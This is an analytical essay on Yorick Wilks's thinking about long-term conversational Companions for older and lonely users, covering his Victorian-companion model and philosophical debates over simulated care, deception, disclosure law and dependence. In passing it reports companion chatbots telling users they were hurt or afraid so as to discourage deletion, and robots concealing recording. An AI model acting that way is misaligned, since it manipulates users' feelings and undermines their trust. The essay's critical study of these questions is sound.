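# Yorick Wilks on the ethics of artificial companions: attachment, deception and personal memory

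## What Wilks meant by a companion, and his Victorian model

Yorick Wilks (1939–2023) was a British computer scientist who worked for six decades on getting computers to handle ordinary language, and for the last two on what living with such a machine would be like. He read philosophy at Cambridge, built a translation program at Stanford in the early 1970s, and later set up research groups in New Mexico and Sheffield, according to an obituary by Tait, Gaizauskas and Bontcheva (2023). In 1997 a team with Wilks as chief researcher won the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for conversational programs, according to a post for the bookseller Powell's by the team's sponsor, David Levy. From November 2006 to October 2010 Wilks coordinated Companions, a project to build a talking program that would stay with one user for a long time and learn their preferences and wishes (Oxford Internet Institute,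 *Companions*). The European Commission contributed more than €10 million, and teams from seven European countries and the United States took part (CORDIS, *Virtual companions making interaction more social*). The prototypes included a Senior Companion, which talked with older people about their photographs, and a Health and Fitness Companion, which asked its owner about the day's run.

Wilks set the idea out in a 2006 report for the Oxford Internet Institute, *Artificial Companions as a New Kind of Interface to the Future Internet*, which he classed as "speculative technology" and not as social science. He argued that information about each of us was piling up online, that most citizens would be unable to manage it alone, and that a persistent personal agent could manage it for them, beginning with the old and the young. In 2010 he edited a book of essays, *Close Engagements with Artificial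 Companions*, whose contributors disagreed with him and with one another. In July of that year he gave a workshop paper in Uppsala, *Is a Companion a distinctive kind of relationship with a machine?* A 2014 paper with Jan Jasiewicz described CALONIS, a prototype for a veteran with a brain injury and severe memory loss. The last of his main texts on the subject is a public lecture at Gresham College in London, *Making Information Personal* (2018). Wilks reused long stretches of the Uppsala paper in the lecture, so comparing the two shows what he still believed after eight years and what he had changed without saying so.

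### Five defining features

By a Companion, with a capital C, Wilks meant a conversational program that serves one person over years and knows a great deal about them. He gave it five distinguishing features, in nearly the same words in 2010 and 2018:

1. It has no overriding task, and its conversation never reaches a point where it is finished, although it may complete particular jobs along the way.
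2. It can keep up a conversation over a very long period, ideally its user's whole life.
3. It belongs to one person, serves that person's interests and knows a great deal about them. In principle it could hold all the information that goes with a life.
4. It forms some kind of relationship with the user, where that is appropriate, including aspects that people associate with the word "emotion".
5. It is more than an interface to the internet, but it needs the internet to find things out and to act, for instance by booking a restaurant or calling a doctor.

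These features exclude two familiar kinds of program. A system that sells train tickets has one task, and the conversation ends once it has issued the ticket. A chatbot can ramble indefinitely but has no memory of the user. In 2010 Wilks had in mind the descendants of ELIZA and PARRY, conversation programs of the 1960s and 1970s that picked their replies from a prepared stock. In a 2018 lecture his examples were the help agents on airline websites, and Siri and Alexa, which in his account began afresh with every input. Earlier in that lecture, though, he had called Siri and Alexa the first commercial attempts to bring talking Companions into people's lives. The two remarks are compatible only if a product can come closer to being a Companion by degrees, and if memory of the user was what those products most lacked.

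In the 2010 version, Wilks wrote that "shared initiative is essential" to the relationship with the user, meaning that either party could open a subject. The 2018 version omits this condition. Wilks gave no reason for dropping it, and his later examples still have the Companion asking questions unprompted.

None of the five features requires a body. Wilks's favourite picture was of an old person on a sofa beside a "furry handbag" that was warm, light to carry, chatty and probably without a screen. Other contributors to the 2010 book *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* had quite different pictures in mind, and the computer scientist Judith Masthoff complained in her 2011 review that the word "companion" no longer had a clear meaning. She owned a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and it had never occurred to her that it was a companion until she read the afterword, which Wilks wrote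 with Malcolm Peltu. Her complaint is fair, because a Roomba holds no conversation and has no information about its owner's life, so Wilks was using the word more loosely there than his own five features allowed.

The linguist Stephen Pulman offered the book a rival definition, which Masthoff thought a sensible start. On Pulman's account, a companion must have intentions towards its owner, recognise the owner as an individual, behave predictably, predict the owner's behaviour, and have some independence. Because he does not require conversation, a dog can qualify. Wilks's features exclude dogs, even though he remarked in both texts that "dogs make excellent Companions and know nothing". He meant that an animal needs no knowledge to be a Companion, but something that talks does. People find it hard to sustain a long relationship with a talker who remembers neither what they said nor what it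 said itself.

### The lady's companion and her fourteen traits

The definition leaves a Companion's manner almost entirely open. It mentions emotion but doesn't specify how much of it the user should see. Wilks based his answer on a figure from the nineteenth-century household.

A Victorian lady's companion was a woman, often a gentlewoman short of money, whom a wealthier woman paid to keep her company. She was preferably educated, and her work was mainly conversation and entertainment, with little nursing. Wilks thought the job had since moved towards social care, and he quoted a 2007 advertisement from a 47-year-old woman in New Jersey who offered herself as a companion to the elderly, with eleven years' experience, "very reliable and respectful". He acknowledged that the old job was unpleasant. The novelist Fanny Burney called one such woman a "toad-eater", which Francis Grose's 1811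 dictionary, cited by Wilks, explained as a poor relation or reduced gentlewoman who served a great family as the butt of its practical jokes and bad temper. The word originally referred to a travelling quack's assistant, who had to eat toads in public when people still believed them poisonous, and swallowing toads came to mean swallowing insults.

Wilks drew fourteen traits of the ideal Victorian Companion from this job. He listed them together, but they fall into four groups.

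| Group | Traits |
|---|---|
| Reserve | Politeness; modesty; emotions firmly under control |
| Discretion | Discretion; trustworthiness |
| Good company | Wit; cheerfulness; being well informed; being diverting; a long-term relationship if possible |
| Subordinate position | Knowing their place; dependence; looks are irrelevant; limited socialising with other Companions off duty |

"Dependence" here means the companion's dependence on her employer, which is separate from the worry that users may come to depend on the machine. The restriction on socialising concerns gossip, which Wilks expected Companions to engage in eventually without their owners' knowledge. He took more seriously the question of how a machine might keep a secret, and he thought this would be easier to program than his critics did.

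In the Uppsala paper, Wilks called the Victorian model a "semi-serious" proposal, offered the list "in no scientific manner", and asked what anyone could have except a priori thoughts while the technology was at such an early stage. By 2018 he had dropped "semi-serious" but kept the admission about his method.

### The case for restraint

Wilks never laid the argument out step by step, but it is clear enough. People may not want a machine that keeps displaying feeling, and well-chosen words can express concern without such displays. So a talking machine does better with a restrained manner than with an effusive one.

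Wilks had some indirect evidence for his claim that people may find displays of emotion unwelcome. He cited a 1997 study by Cheepen and Monaghan, who found that excessive politeness and endless thanks repelled cash machine customers. The customers knew they were dealing with a machine, and the feigned sincerity jarred. He also cited Wallis and colleagues, who reported in 2001 that many people found computer conversationalists "chippy" or "cocky". Neither finding is about emotion as such. The cash machines put people off by being polite, which is the first quality on Wilks's own list, and cockiness is fairly close to wit, which is also on it. The two findings support a narrower point about tone, which is that people are quick to dislike a manner they cannot take as sincere. A machine that says less is therefore less likely to put them off.

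The claim about language is better grounded. Wilks observed that language disguises emotion as much as it reveals it, and that the power to please, soothe or offend depends heavily on skill with words, regardless of facial expression or gesture. Foreign speakers often give offence without meaning to or noticing, because nobody taught them when to say "Sir" and when to use a first name. If these choices matter so much, a machine that made them well could comfort someone without having a face. That suits the furry handbag, and it explains why Wilks could say that his list "implies care for the mental and emotional state of the user" while keeping emotion firmly under control.

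The same texts contain another reason for restraint, although Wilks did not make the connection. Programs of the period judged the feeling in a sentence largely by scoring its words separately. "Cancer" counted as negative, so a program could mistake "I have found a cure for cancer" for bad news, and chatbots had congratulated people on the deaths of relatives. When a machine misreads feelings, the mistake is less awkward if its reaction is muted. Later language models have largely solved this problem, so this reason for restraint is now much weaker.

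The English-language Companion from his own project, however, did express emotion. It analysed the user's voice and the content of their speech, then used a set of rules to choose an "emovoice" for its reply, which could be positive or negative, active or passive, or neutral. CORDIS called this ability to express interest and empathy "new and exciting" and said that users often need it. Eight years after the project ended, Wilks told his Gresham audience, without naming the project's own prototype, that many research Companions pressed their explicit emotion on people all the time, and that he thought this might be a mistake.

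Wilks also said in favour of his list that he would personally "find it hard to abuse any computer" with those characteristics. This is the weakest part of his case. The women employed as toad-eaters had to be polite and modest and know their place to keep their position, and some employers abused them anyway. Their dependence and low status made the abuse easy. Wilks may well have been right about himself, but the history he quoted a page earlier is evidence against expecting the same of other users.

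Dogs complicate Wilks's preference for emotional restraint in a companion. He conceded that pet owners enjoy open displays of emotion and look for them, especially from dogs. He was also fond of Paro, a furry robotic seal that cannot speak but wriggles like a live animal when held, and he praised such toys for putting emotion at the centre of a relationship. He answered that animals and toys do not speak, and that speech changes what a display of feeling does. It may, but people who talk to each other also laugh, wince and smile, and nobody supposes that speech makes this unwelcome. Dogs at least show that restraint cannot be a general rule for companionship. Wilks had no evidence of how users respond to effusive talking machines, which he would have needed to make restraint a rule for them.

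Will Lowe, another contributor to the 2010 book, pointed out that a Companion might sometimes have to act as a gym trainer, and Wilks agreed that a rather harsh attitude could then be best. He added the case of a Companion that keeps a driver awake by telling jokes and probably by shouting. Neither Companion has its emotions under control in the Victorian sense, so Wilks gave up the idea that a Companion must have one personality. Pulman held that a consistent personality was a condition of being a companion. Wilks replied that this holds for human beings, in whom multiple personalities are a sickness, but that there is no reason to expect it of a machine. He suggested that the user might have access to an "agency" of Companions, or, as he put it in 2018, "a sort of caring subcommittee", all drawing on the same knowledge of the user's history and present state.

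This makes room for the trainer but reduces the lady's companion to one member of the subcommittee, perhaps its chair. And once users choose the Companion's manner, Wilks has little argument against someone choosing a gushing one. He seems to have accepted this. In the abstract of his chapter *On being a Victorian Companion* (2010), he warned against underestimating the user's preference and doubted whether users want Companions to be polite or agreeable. He also suggested there that many Companions might grow steadily more like their owners in voice, face, personality and memories, as people believe dogs do, though it is hard to picture a lady's companion changing in this way.

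In their afterword, Peltu and Wilks listed features that companions should have, including being "cheerful even when faced with difficult problems". Masthoff asked whether this was really essential and doubted that she could cope with an eternally cheerful companion. Cheerfulness is also among the fourteen Victorian traits, where it is hard to reconcile with controlled emotion, since unbroken cheerfulness is itself a constant display of emotion. Wilks's best reply is in the Uppsala paper, where he discussed whether a Companion should try to lift a sad user's mood or be sad along with them. He thought that there was no general answer and that the Companion should ask: "Do you want me to cheer you up or would you rather stay miserable?" A Companion that asks this is tactful and is cheerful only on request, so Wilks would have needed to reword the cheerfulness item in his list to match.

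Masthoff also noted that the book contained very little about actual users. Most contributors wrote about what companions should be like or what engineers were building. The Victorian model also lacks input from users. Wilks argued for it on grounds of taste, supported by a good observation about language. It is a reasonable default for a machine whose user has not yet said what they want.

### Servant, friend or dog

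Daniela Romano, another contributor to the 2010 book, took friendship as her model. *Look, emotion, language and behavior in a believable virtual Companion* asked whether a synthetic character in a virtual world could have the qualities of a good friend, who makes you laugh, shares your deepest emotions and listens when you need it. Such a character would have to both understand and express emotions, and by Masthoff's account Romano considered this ability crucial. Romano and Wilks disagreed because they chose different human models. A friend who never shared her feelings would seem cold, but an employee can be attentive for years without telling her employer how she feels, and the employer may prefer that.

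Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who has written widely on robot ethics, wanted machines to be less human than either of them did. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) she argued that we own robots and determine their goals and behaviour, directly or through how we design their intelligence. She concluded that we should not describe them as persons or assign them legal or moral responsibility. In her view, humanising robots further dehumanises real people and leads us to make worse decisions about where resources and responsibility should go. In *Clones should not be slaves* (2015) she restated the design rule that follows from this argument. We will own whatever we manufacture, and nobody should own a moral subject, so we should choose to build robots without the traits that would make them moral subjects.

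She later regretted her title. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, she said that people cannot separate the word "slave" from the idea of a human being who is owned, and that readers thought she was recommending robots that were human and badly treated.

Bryson's objection to the word "companion" also applies to Wilks's metaphor of the lady's companion. In practice their views were close. Wilks also treated the machine as a servant, and in the Uppsala paper he described a Companion that books a table as acting "as an agent or slave of the user", with no goals of its own. He allowed an exception for emergencies, when a Companion whose user had stopped responding might call a doctor because it had a permanent goal about the user's safety, though people would have given it that goal too. He and Bryson differ in how they would have the user picture the machine.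 Bryson would have us think of an appliance, whereas the lady's companion was a person, and a user who thinks of a machine as one is already humanising it. Wilks could answer that people humanise talking machines whatever they are told, having felt guilty even about neglected electronic pets, and that a reserved figure is a safer one to have in mind than a close friend. He did not make that argument explicitly, but his position needs it.

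Wilks used the dog as a model for a kind of responsibility between that of a person and that of an appliance. In his chapter on the Victorian Companion, he pointed out that English common law already gives dogs a status of this kind. It holds them partly answerable for what they do, although they are not people, and it allows that each dog has a character open to judgment. A court can consider whether a particular dog is vicious or gentle without granting that it is a person. Wilks thought that the law might treat a complex software agent in a similar way, judging it by its record and disposition. He had asked at the front of the book, in *Introducing artificial Companions*, what level of legal responsibility to expect of complex web agents in the near future.

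The comparison is useful, but it supports less than Wilks claimed. Under the common law, a dog's keeper was traditionally liable for harm it did if he knew it was vicious. The dog's character was evidence, but the liability stayed with a person. Applied to Companions, this approach would let a court examine how a particular program tends to behave, which would be useful when the program has adapted to one user for years and no longer behaves like other copies. It would not make the program responsible for anything. Bryson could accept nearly all of this, since she objects to shifting responsibility from people onto machines.

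In 2019 Wilks and a co-author proposed a more ambitious role for the Companion, as a "moral orthosis" that would support a person's moral understanding as a brace supports a leg. It would use information about its user's habits, choices and confessions to explain why that user had acted as they did. They imagined people consulting it about their own conduct as a form of therapy, whereas a Victorian lady's companion would have overstepped her role by volunteering such a service.

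## Whether a companion that simulates care deceives its user

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA in the 1960s, was surprised that some of his students wanted to be alone with it. ELIZA turned strings of words from what they typed into questions, without understanding any of it. Weizenbaum came to regard these relationships as immoral because such a program could win trust only by a trick. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, Turkle (2007) remembers being less worried when she taught with him at MIT. She thought the students could see how simple the program was and had decided to talk to it as if it were a person.

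Whether ELIZA deceived its users depends on what they believed. The user of a Companion could be wrong about it in three ways. They might think a human is answering. They might know it is a machine but think it feels concern for them. Or they might think it understands what they tell it. A user can make one of these mistakes without making the others. An old man who watched his daughter take the furry handbag out of its box will not think it is human, but he may well think it worries about him. Most of what Wilks wrote about deception concerns the belief that the machine is human, whereas most of his critics were worried about the other two beliefs.

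### Sparrow's argument against robot pets

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the argument that Wilks most disliked. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, was writing mainly about AIBO, a plastic robot dog that wagged its tail and displayed six "emotions". Sony's publicity called it a companion "with real emotions and instincts". Hardly anyone could have mistaken AIBO for a live dog, so the argument is about imagined affection. It has three steps:

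1. The comfort of a robot pet rests on delusion. A real dog has experiences, shares them with its owner and returns affection, and these are the things that make its company valuable. A robot has no experiences. Its owner can get the same comfort only by believing, consciously or not, that it loves them back.
2. We have a duty to ourselves to see the world accurately. Sparrow calls this duty weak and allows that some self-deception does people good. He thinks that it binds us when a delusion leads us to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.
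3. It is therefore wrong to make robot pets with the intention of encouraging this delusion. It may also be wrong if the makers merely foresee it.

Sparrow calls the owners' mistake foolish or misguided and reserves the word "unethical" for designers and manufacturers. To support the second judgment, he imagines connecting our grandparents to a virtual-reality machine that convinces them they are dancing and skiing while they lie in a drab room in a nursing home. He expects few people to find this acceptable, even if the grandparents learned the truth and wanted to stay connected. He considers a robot that people treat as a toy no worse than a television or a spinning top, and he accepts that his argument would no longer apply if someone built a robot with a real personality.

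Wilks replied to Sparrow in *CALONIS*, a 2014 paper he wrote with Jasiewicz about a prototype companion for a brain-injured veteran. The reply is plainly his own, since it slips into the first person singular. He found Sparrow's argument smug and compared it to Book 10 of the *Republic*, where Plato excludes artists from the ideal city because he considers their representations of nature delusory. Wilks wrote that he was aware of no obligation to see the world as it is, and that artists and the people who make toys and computer games recognise none either.

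This is a poor reply to Sparrow's argument. Readers know that a novel is fiction, and Sparrow had already exempted toys and games because people know that they are pretence too. An artist who depends on the public not knowing what it is looking at is a forger, and nobody considers it Platonic to object to forgery. Wilks can't have thought that accuracy doesn't matter to people, either. In his 2018 lecture he wanted a Companion to help old people work out which of their marriages they were in when their father died, and nobody would want that help if a pleasant but confused memory were just as good.

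Wilks would have done better to use the comparison with art against Sparrow's first step. People cry over characters in novels without believing that the characters exist, so strong feeling does not prove a false belief. Sparrow considers owners who say they love their robot but know it is inanimate. He concludes that if they are reporting their feelings accurately, they must have mistaken beliefs at a subconscious level. It is hard to see what an owner could say or do to refute this. The guilt that people felt over neglected Tamagotchis, which Wilks liked to mention, is easier to explain as a feeling that needed no belief. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions of talking machines to stage magic, and a magician's audience also enjoys what it knows is an illusion.

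Turkle describes an experiment from 2001 in which she and her colleagues introduced thirty children, aged 5 to 13, to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. The children treated it as a creature with needs and a sense of humour, and when one of its arms broke they wanted to sing and dance to cheer it up. Cog's main developer, Brian Scassellati, then spent about half an hour with each child explaining how the robot tracked eyes and imitated movement, and showed them the instructions scrolling up a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again. Perhaps they still believed that Cog liked them, or perhaps their behaviour had never depended on a belief about its inner workings, so the explanation gave them no reason to change it. Sparrow's argument depends on the first explanation and Wilks's on the second, but the children's behaviour fits both, so the experiment does not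 settle the question.

The comparison with fiction does not fully hold. A Companion, by Wilks's own definition, has no set ending, and unlike a character in a novel, it talks to its user about the user. No reader will act on a character's line "I was worried about you", but a user who hears it from a Companion may decide that there is no need to ring anyone else that evening. That user has relied on the sentence as a report, so it matters whether it is true.

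### Older users and unintended deception

Wilks had met Sparrow's argument in a chapter of the book he edited. In *Living with robots* (2010), Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey considered robot carers and Companions for "people with aging brains" and quoted Sparrow at length. They argued that anyone who thinks all deceit is wrong will oppose care robots altogether, and that those who think the benefit to an old person is worth a little untruth still have to ask whether it outweighs a possible erosion of society's moral standards.

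Wilks and Jasiewicz rejected the choice because they thought deceit was "no essential part" of using such machines. If users did not care whether an agent was human, nobody had cheated them. If it ever became important to know how to treat the agent, people would need an ethics for treating automata, which an accusation of deceit would not supply. They thought it infantilising to assume that "the old or demented" differ from everyone else in this. They also argued that anyone worried about the erosion of standards would have to dismiss all science fiction too.

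The charge of infantilising is partly right. Being eighty is no reason to suppose that someone cannot tell a machine from a friend, and writers on care robots do sometimes conflate age with confusion. But Wilks also conflated them, in the phrase "the old or demented". Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to remember an explanation from one hour to the next, and it is no more patronising to take account of this than to take account of deafness.

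The claim that deceit is inessential depends on what counts as deceit. Wilks seems to have thought that deceit requires somebody to pretend. But Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception does not require an intention to deceive. They focus on the person who ends up with the false belief rather than on whoever caused it. A robot's appearance and behaviour can lead people to overestimate its abilities or to think it sentient, even if its designers did not intend this.

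If causing a false belief is enough for deception, then deception is very common, since even a stick that looks bent in water would count. Sharkey and Sharkey avoid this difficulty by separating deception from wrongdoing. They hold that deception by social robots is wrong when it harms individuals or society. This distinction seems right. It removes Wilks's defence that nobody meant to mislead, but it also requires his critics to show harm, and a false belief that makes an old man slightly happier does not show harm by itself.

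*Robot Betrayal* (2020), by the philosopher John Danaher, supports Wilks's position more strongly than Wilks's own arguments do. Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception. A robot may mislead people about the outside world, signal an inner state or capacity that it lacks, or conceal one that it has. Simulated care belongs to the second kind, which Danaher calls superficial state deception. He argues that this is best not thought of as deception, roughly because we also have only behaviour to go on with other people, so a machine that consistently behaves as if it cares has met the same test. His strongest objection is to concealment, which he describes as betrayal. An example would be a robot that appears to look away while it continues recording.

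Danaher's reason is less convincing for machines that talk. With other people we have more than behaviour to go on, since they are built as we are and did not learn their kind words by training on everyone else's. When a machine expresses concern because its makers selected for such expressions, that is weaker evidence of concern than the same words from a neighbour. But it does not show that the machine feels nothing, so an honest Companion would have to avoid confidently claiming or denying feelings.

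Turkle's objection would stand even if nobody held a false belief. In her view, a relationship depends on what the robot feels as well as what the person feels. She describes Ruth, a 72-year-old in a nursing home whose son had broken off contact. Ruth decided that Paro, the robotic seal, was as depressed as she was, and comforted herself by comforting it. Turkle insists that Paro "understands nothing, senses nothing, and cares nothing" for the person holding it, and asks whether attachments based on such a fiction can be good for us as moral beings, however good they feel.

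Turkle's strongest example is Richard, a former colleague left severely disabled by a car accident. Some of his nurses had hurt him on purpose, and one had dragged him by his tubes. He granted that a robot would never do that, but he still preferred the sadist, because "that person who dragged me by my tubes had a story" and he could find out about it. Richard was under no illusion about robots. He thought a machine lacked something he wanted from company, and being told truthfully what the machine was would not have provided it. But Turkle also met Jonathan, aged 74, who would rather have told his problems to a robot than to a person because the robot would not criticise him. Authenticity mattered a great deal to Richard and apparently not much to Jonathan. It is therefore a strong reason to tell users what they are getting, but a weaker reason to refuse a companion to those who want one.

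### Not caring and not pretending

Wilks's two claims about whether users would know they were talking to a machine are in tension. In 2014 Wilks and Jasiewicz wrote that with artificial agents we will increasingly "not know whether it is human or not and we will not care". Wilks already received phone calls from companies without knowing whether the speaker was real, and he said that, like most people, he did not mind. In 2018 he told his Gresham audience that Companions were not meant to fool anyone, because they would "not pretend to be human at all".

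Both claims could logically be true, since a caller can leave the matter open without pretending anything. But the phone call is a bad model for a Companion. It lasts two minutes and has one purpose, like the ticket-selling systems that Wilks excluded from his definition, and it matters very little who is speaking. It matters much more to someone who has confided in a voice for ten years. The 2018 claim is the better one, and Wilks and Jasiewicz move towards it a page later in the 2014 paper, where they conclude from their trial that the automated Companion should not attempt to pose as a person.

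Wilks's own examples also count against the idea that people will not care whether they are dealing with a machine. To show that human contact is not always preferable, he cited the computer scientist Donald Michie's remark that drivers prefer traffic lights to a policeman directing traffic, because lights are fair and dispassionate. He added the examples of welfare claimants faced with prejudiced clerks and a Muslim patient who might choose a robot over a doctor of the opposite sex. All of these people care whether they are dealing with a machine, and they could not choose one without knowing it was a machine.

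His 2018 sentence has a different weakness in the word "because", since a machine can fool people without pretending to be human. The cash machine customers knew they were facing a machine but, by Wilks's account, its "feigned sincerity" repelled them. He used the example to argue for emotional restraint, but it also shows that a machine's admission that it is a machine does not settle whether its simulated care deceives users. The customers saw through the pretence because it was a fixed phrase, endlessly repeated. Modern chatbots vary their words and respond to what the user has just said, so users today may not notice the pretence as easily.

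Wilks openly described how a Companion can seem to understand more than it does. When a user mentions Paris, it can look the city up on Wikipedia and ask whether they saw the Eiffel Tower, which gives "a plausible illusion of general knowledge". He presented this as a useful technique and did not ask whether it misled anyone. It matters little if the user only concludes that the machine is well informed, which is usually true of current language models. It would matter more if the user concluded that a machine that asks good questions about Paris must also understand what it meant to go there on honeymoon with a husband who has since died.

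### The CALONIS patient

Wilks and Jasiewicz reported one trial, with a single participant, the veteran Patient X. He had no long-term memory, found simple tasks difficult and never started a topic of conversation. His wife looked after him full time. Wilks and Jasiewicz wanted CALONIS to establish some relationship with him "by any means", a "stickiness" that would let it, for instance, get him to indicate where he was going when he left the building.

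Before the program was ready, the researchers ran a Wizard-of-Oz test, in which a hidden person supplied the replies and X believed they came from a machine. He responded far better than when a person put the same utterances to him, which surprised the researchers and his therapists. The researchers judged this by the number of answers that went beyond yes or no. Wilks and Jasiewicz do not report the counts or the number of sessions. They also mention that X would always reply with something, "even if quite random", so a longer answer need not mean he was more engaged. In one conversation, with his wife listening, he said he was not married. She said afterwards that she would have liked to have such conversations with him herself.

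In this case X mistook a person for a machine, the reverse of the false belief that critics usually fear. Wilks and Jasiewicz thought it unclear whether he should learn the truth if believing that the person was a machine made him more willing to talk. The question is reasonable, but it involves the same trade-off that the Sharkeys had described, in which carers go along with an untruth for its benefits. Wilks and Jasiewicz had dismissed that trade-off as irrelevant a page or two earlier in the same paper.

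If the result held up, it would favour Wilks. Makers have no reason to disguise a machine if a patient talks more freely to it than to a person, and the authors pointed out that an undisguised CALONIS would escape many of the Sharkeys' criticisms. But they acknowledged that this assumes someone so impaired "can fully grasp the machine-person distinction in the first place". If X could not, it means little to say that he believed he was talking to a machine. He may have been responding to the voice, or to the absence of a face watching him, and the trial's results cannot show which.

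For most users, an obvious rule is that the Companion must say what it is when asked. This does almost nothing for X, who never raised a subject. Telling him at the start of each session would be honest, but he might forget before the session ended. Human carers face a similar problem and sometimes tell white lies to spare a patient distress. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) argues that a robot that fully emulated a human carer would therefore occasionally deceive its patients too. It describes some writers who oppose such deception, partly because they fear patients will lose their sense of reality, and others who consider it necessary and inevitable.

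A carer who does not correct a confused patient on a bad afternoon makes a single decision and can be held responsible for it. Building a machine to profess love every day is a policy, and a patient like X cannot consent or object to it. As a middle course, CALONIS could have kept him talking without professing love, and his wife and doctors, who understood what it was even though he did not, could have judged whether he would have wanted it.

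### What people want to know, and what the law requires

People can say in advance what they would want if they had dementia. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 825 American adults aged 25 to 88, 60% of whom were over 64. They asked how comfortable respondents would be, if they had dementia, with their main supporter letting them believe that an artificial companion was a real human. Most (69.3%) said they would be somewhat or very uncomfortable. Comfort fell slightly with age and was lower among women, while people confident with computers had about twice the odds of being more comfortable.

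This counts against Wilks's prediction that we will not care, and it somewhat reverses his charge of infantilising, since older respondents objected slightly more than younger ones. But the respondents were volunteers in an online panel, recruited mostly through one university hospital's records, and they answered in June 2020, before most people had talked to a fluent chatbot. Berridge and colleagues also asked only about mistaking the companion for a human, and someone who would hate that might not mind wrongly thinking that a machine was fond of them.

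A smaller survey from 2020, *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, found less concern. Of the 67 younger adults who answered an open question about their ethical concerns, only 20 raised any. Those 20 most often mentioned deception and reduced human contact, and respondents often excused a concern so long as the robot soothed or stimulated their relative. Open questions tend to draw fewer objections than direct ones, however. The respondents were also thinking about a relative, and people may accept a comforting falsehood more readily for a parent than for themselves.

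Legislators have since required companies, in many cases, to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. California's law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. By default, it also requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

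These duties match what Wilks said in 2018 and would have made his anonymous phone calls harder to defend. They address only the belief that the companion is human. A chatbot can display the required notice and then tell its user that it missed them. Patient X would have gained little from a notice, and he was not the observant and circumspect person described in Article 50. Under a recital to the Act, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability when a system is meant for them, but the recital does not explain how to inform someone who cannot retain the information.

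## Attachment and dependence among lonely and older users

People can know that a companion is a machine and still grow fond of it, or find that they cannot manage without it. Wilks expected both and mostly welcomed them. Critics use "dependence" for either of these and for a third, worse condition, so it helps to distinguish the three.

A user who is attached to a companion enjoys its company and would miss it. Practical reliance means using the companion for jobs that are hard or impossible to do alone. Dependence is harmful when the companion displaces people or abilities that the user would otherwise have kept. Distress at losing a companion is a less certain sign of harm, since people also grieve for dogs and don't usually conclude that having one was a mistake. A user can be attached, reliant and harmfully dependent at the same time. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that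 users often find AI companions reliable both emotionally and practically, because the programs are available at all hours for little or no money and users need not worry about annoying them.

Wilks was most persuasive about practical reliance. In his 2018 lecture, he described intelligent old people shut out by technology because they could not cope with the buttons on a television remote or a mobile phone. They still had to answer councils and utility companies demanding payment, arrange visits from nurses and relatives, order food and remember whether they had taken their pills. A talking Companion could do all this and remind them of the plots of their television serials. He called it an "essential mental prosthesis" that any responsible society would have to support.

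The comparison with a prosthesis suits the people Wilks described. Someone with an artificial leg relies on it completely, and this does them no harm because the real leg was already gone. The comparison fits less well when the person still has the ability. Wilks did not discuss cases such as a man who can manage his own bills with some effort, but may lose that skill if a machine takes over.

Even the Sharkeys, his main critics on elder care, agreed that relying on a machine can free people from a worse reliance. *Granny and the robots*, their survey of the ethics of robot care, retells a woman's account of visiting her husband in hospital. He had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half and was almost in tears. A nurse told her that staff would have changed the sheets if he had wet the bed. A robot wheelchair that took him to the toilet when he asked would have spared him this.

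### From Tamagotchi to "better than nothing"

Wilks's case for giving companions to lonely old people is spread over his texts of 2014 and 2018. Put in order, it has four steps:

1. People readily become attached to machines, even very simple ones.
2. Old people who have pets do better than those who do not, so a companion should do them good too.
3. Many old people have almost no human company.
4. For them, a companion is better than nothing.

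His evidence for the first step was the Tamagotchi, a Japanese electronic pet that was briefly a craze in the West. Sensible people rushed home to play with it so that it would not "pine". Wilks pointed out that the pet pined by showing sad eyes on a tiny screen, and that owners played with it by pushing a feed button. They still felt guilty about neglecting a cheap toy that could not speak.

This is good evidence that people become attached to machines, but it does little to show that the attachment benefits them. The Oxford Internet Institute's description of Wilks's 2010 book called the owners "emotionally dependent". Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) note in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that children were distressed when a neglected Tamagotchi died. Some Tamagotchis, they add, grew up, found a partner and left if they were well looked after, which suggests a kinder way for a companion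 to end a relationship. Users of Replika, a popular companion chatbot, have described similar guilt about deleting or neglecting their accounts, and some chatbots made it worse by saying that they were hurt or afraid. A toy that appears to miss its owner is also very unlike the reserved lady's companion.

A happier example, the talking doll Primo Puel, often appears alongside the Tamagotchi. According to The Oxford Times, a BBC documentary of April 2005 showed an elderly Japanese woman, Akino, kissing her doll and saying how safe she felt with it chattering in the next room. As a remedy for loneliness, she preferred it to praying at her dead husband's shrine. The doll could also record how she moved about the house and alert the health authorities if her routine changed. *Granny and the robots* adds that the makers had designed it as a substitute boyfriend for young single women and were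 surprised by its popularity with old women.

The newspaper column is unsigned. Its passage on the Tamagotchi closely matches the one in Wilks's 2018 lecture, but Akino does not appear in that lecture, the Uppsala paper or the paper on CALONIS, so the story should not be attributed to Wilks. It is also only one woman's testimony, and she was comparing the doll with a shrine rather than with a visitor.

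### Pets and programs

The second step is the weakest. Wilks told his Gresham audience that old people with pets "survive far better than those without", and he expected a Companion to be a "lifespan and health improving object". He gave no source for the first claim, and even if it is true, the pets may not be the reason. Frail people are less likely to take on a dog and more likely to give one up, so pet owners may have been healthier than others their age before they had the pet.

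Some of the benefits of owning a pet would also not carry over to a program. The New Republic's *The One-Armed Robot That Will Look After Me Until I Die* lists less loneliness, less depression and a predictable increase in exercise among the effects that researchers have reported, though it calls the findings "somewhat debated". A program does not need walking, so its user would not get that exercise.

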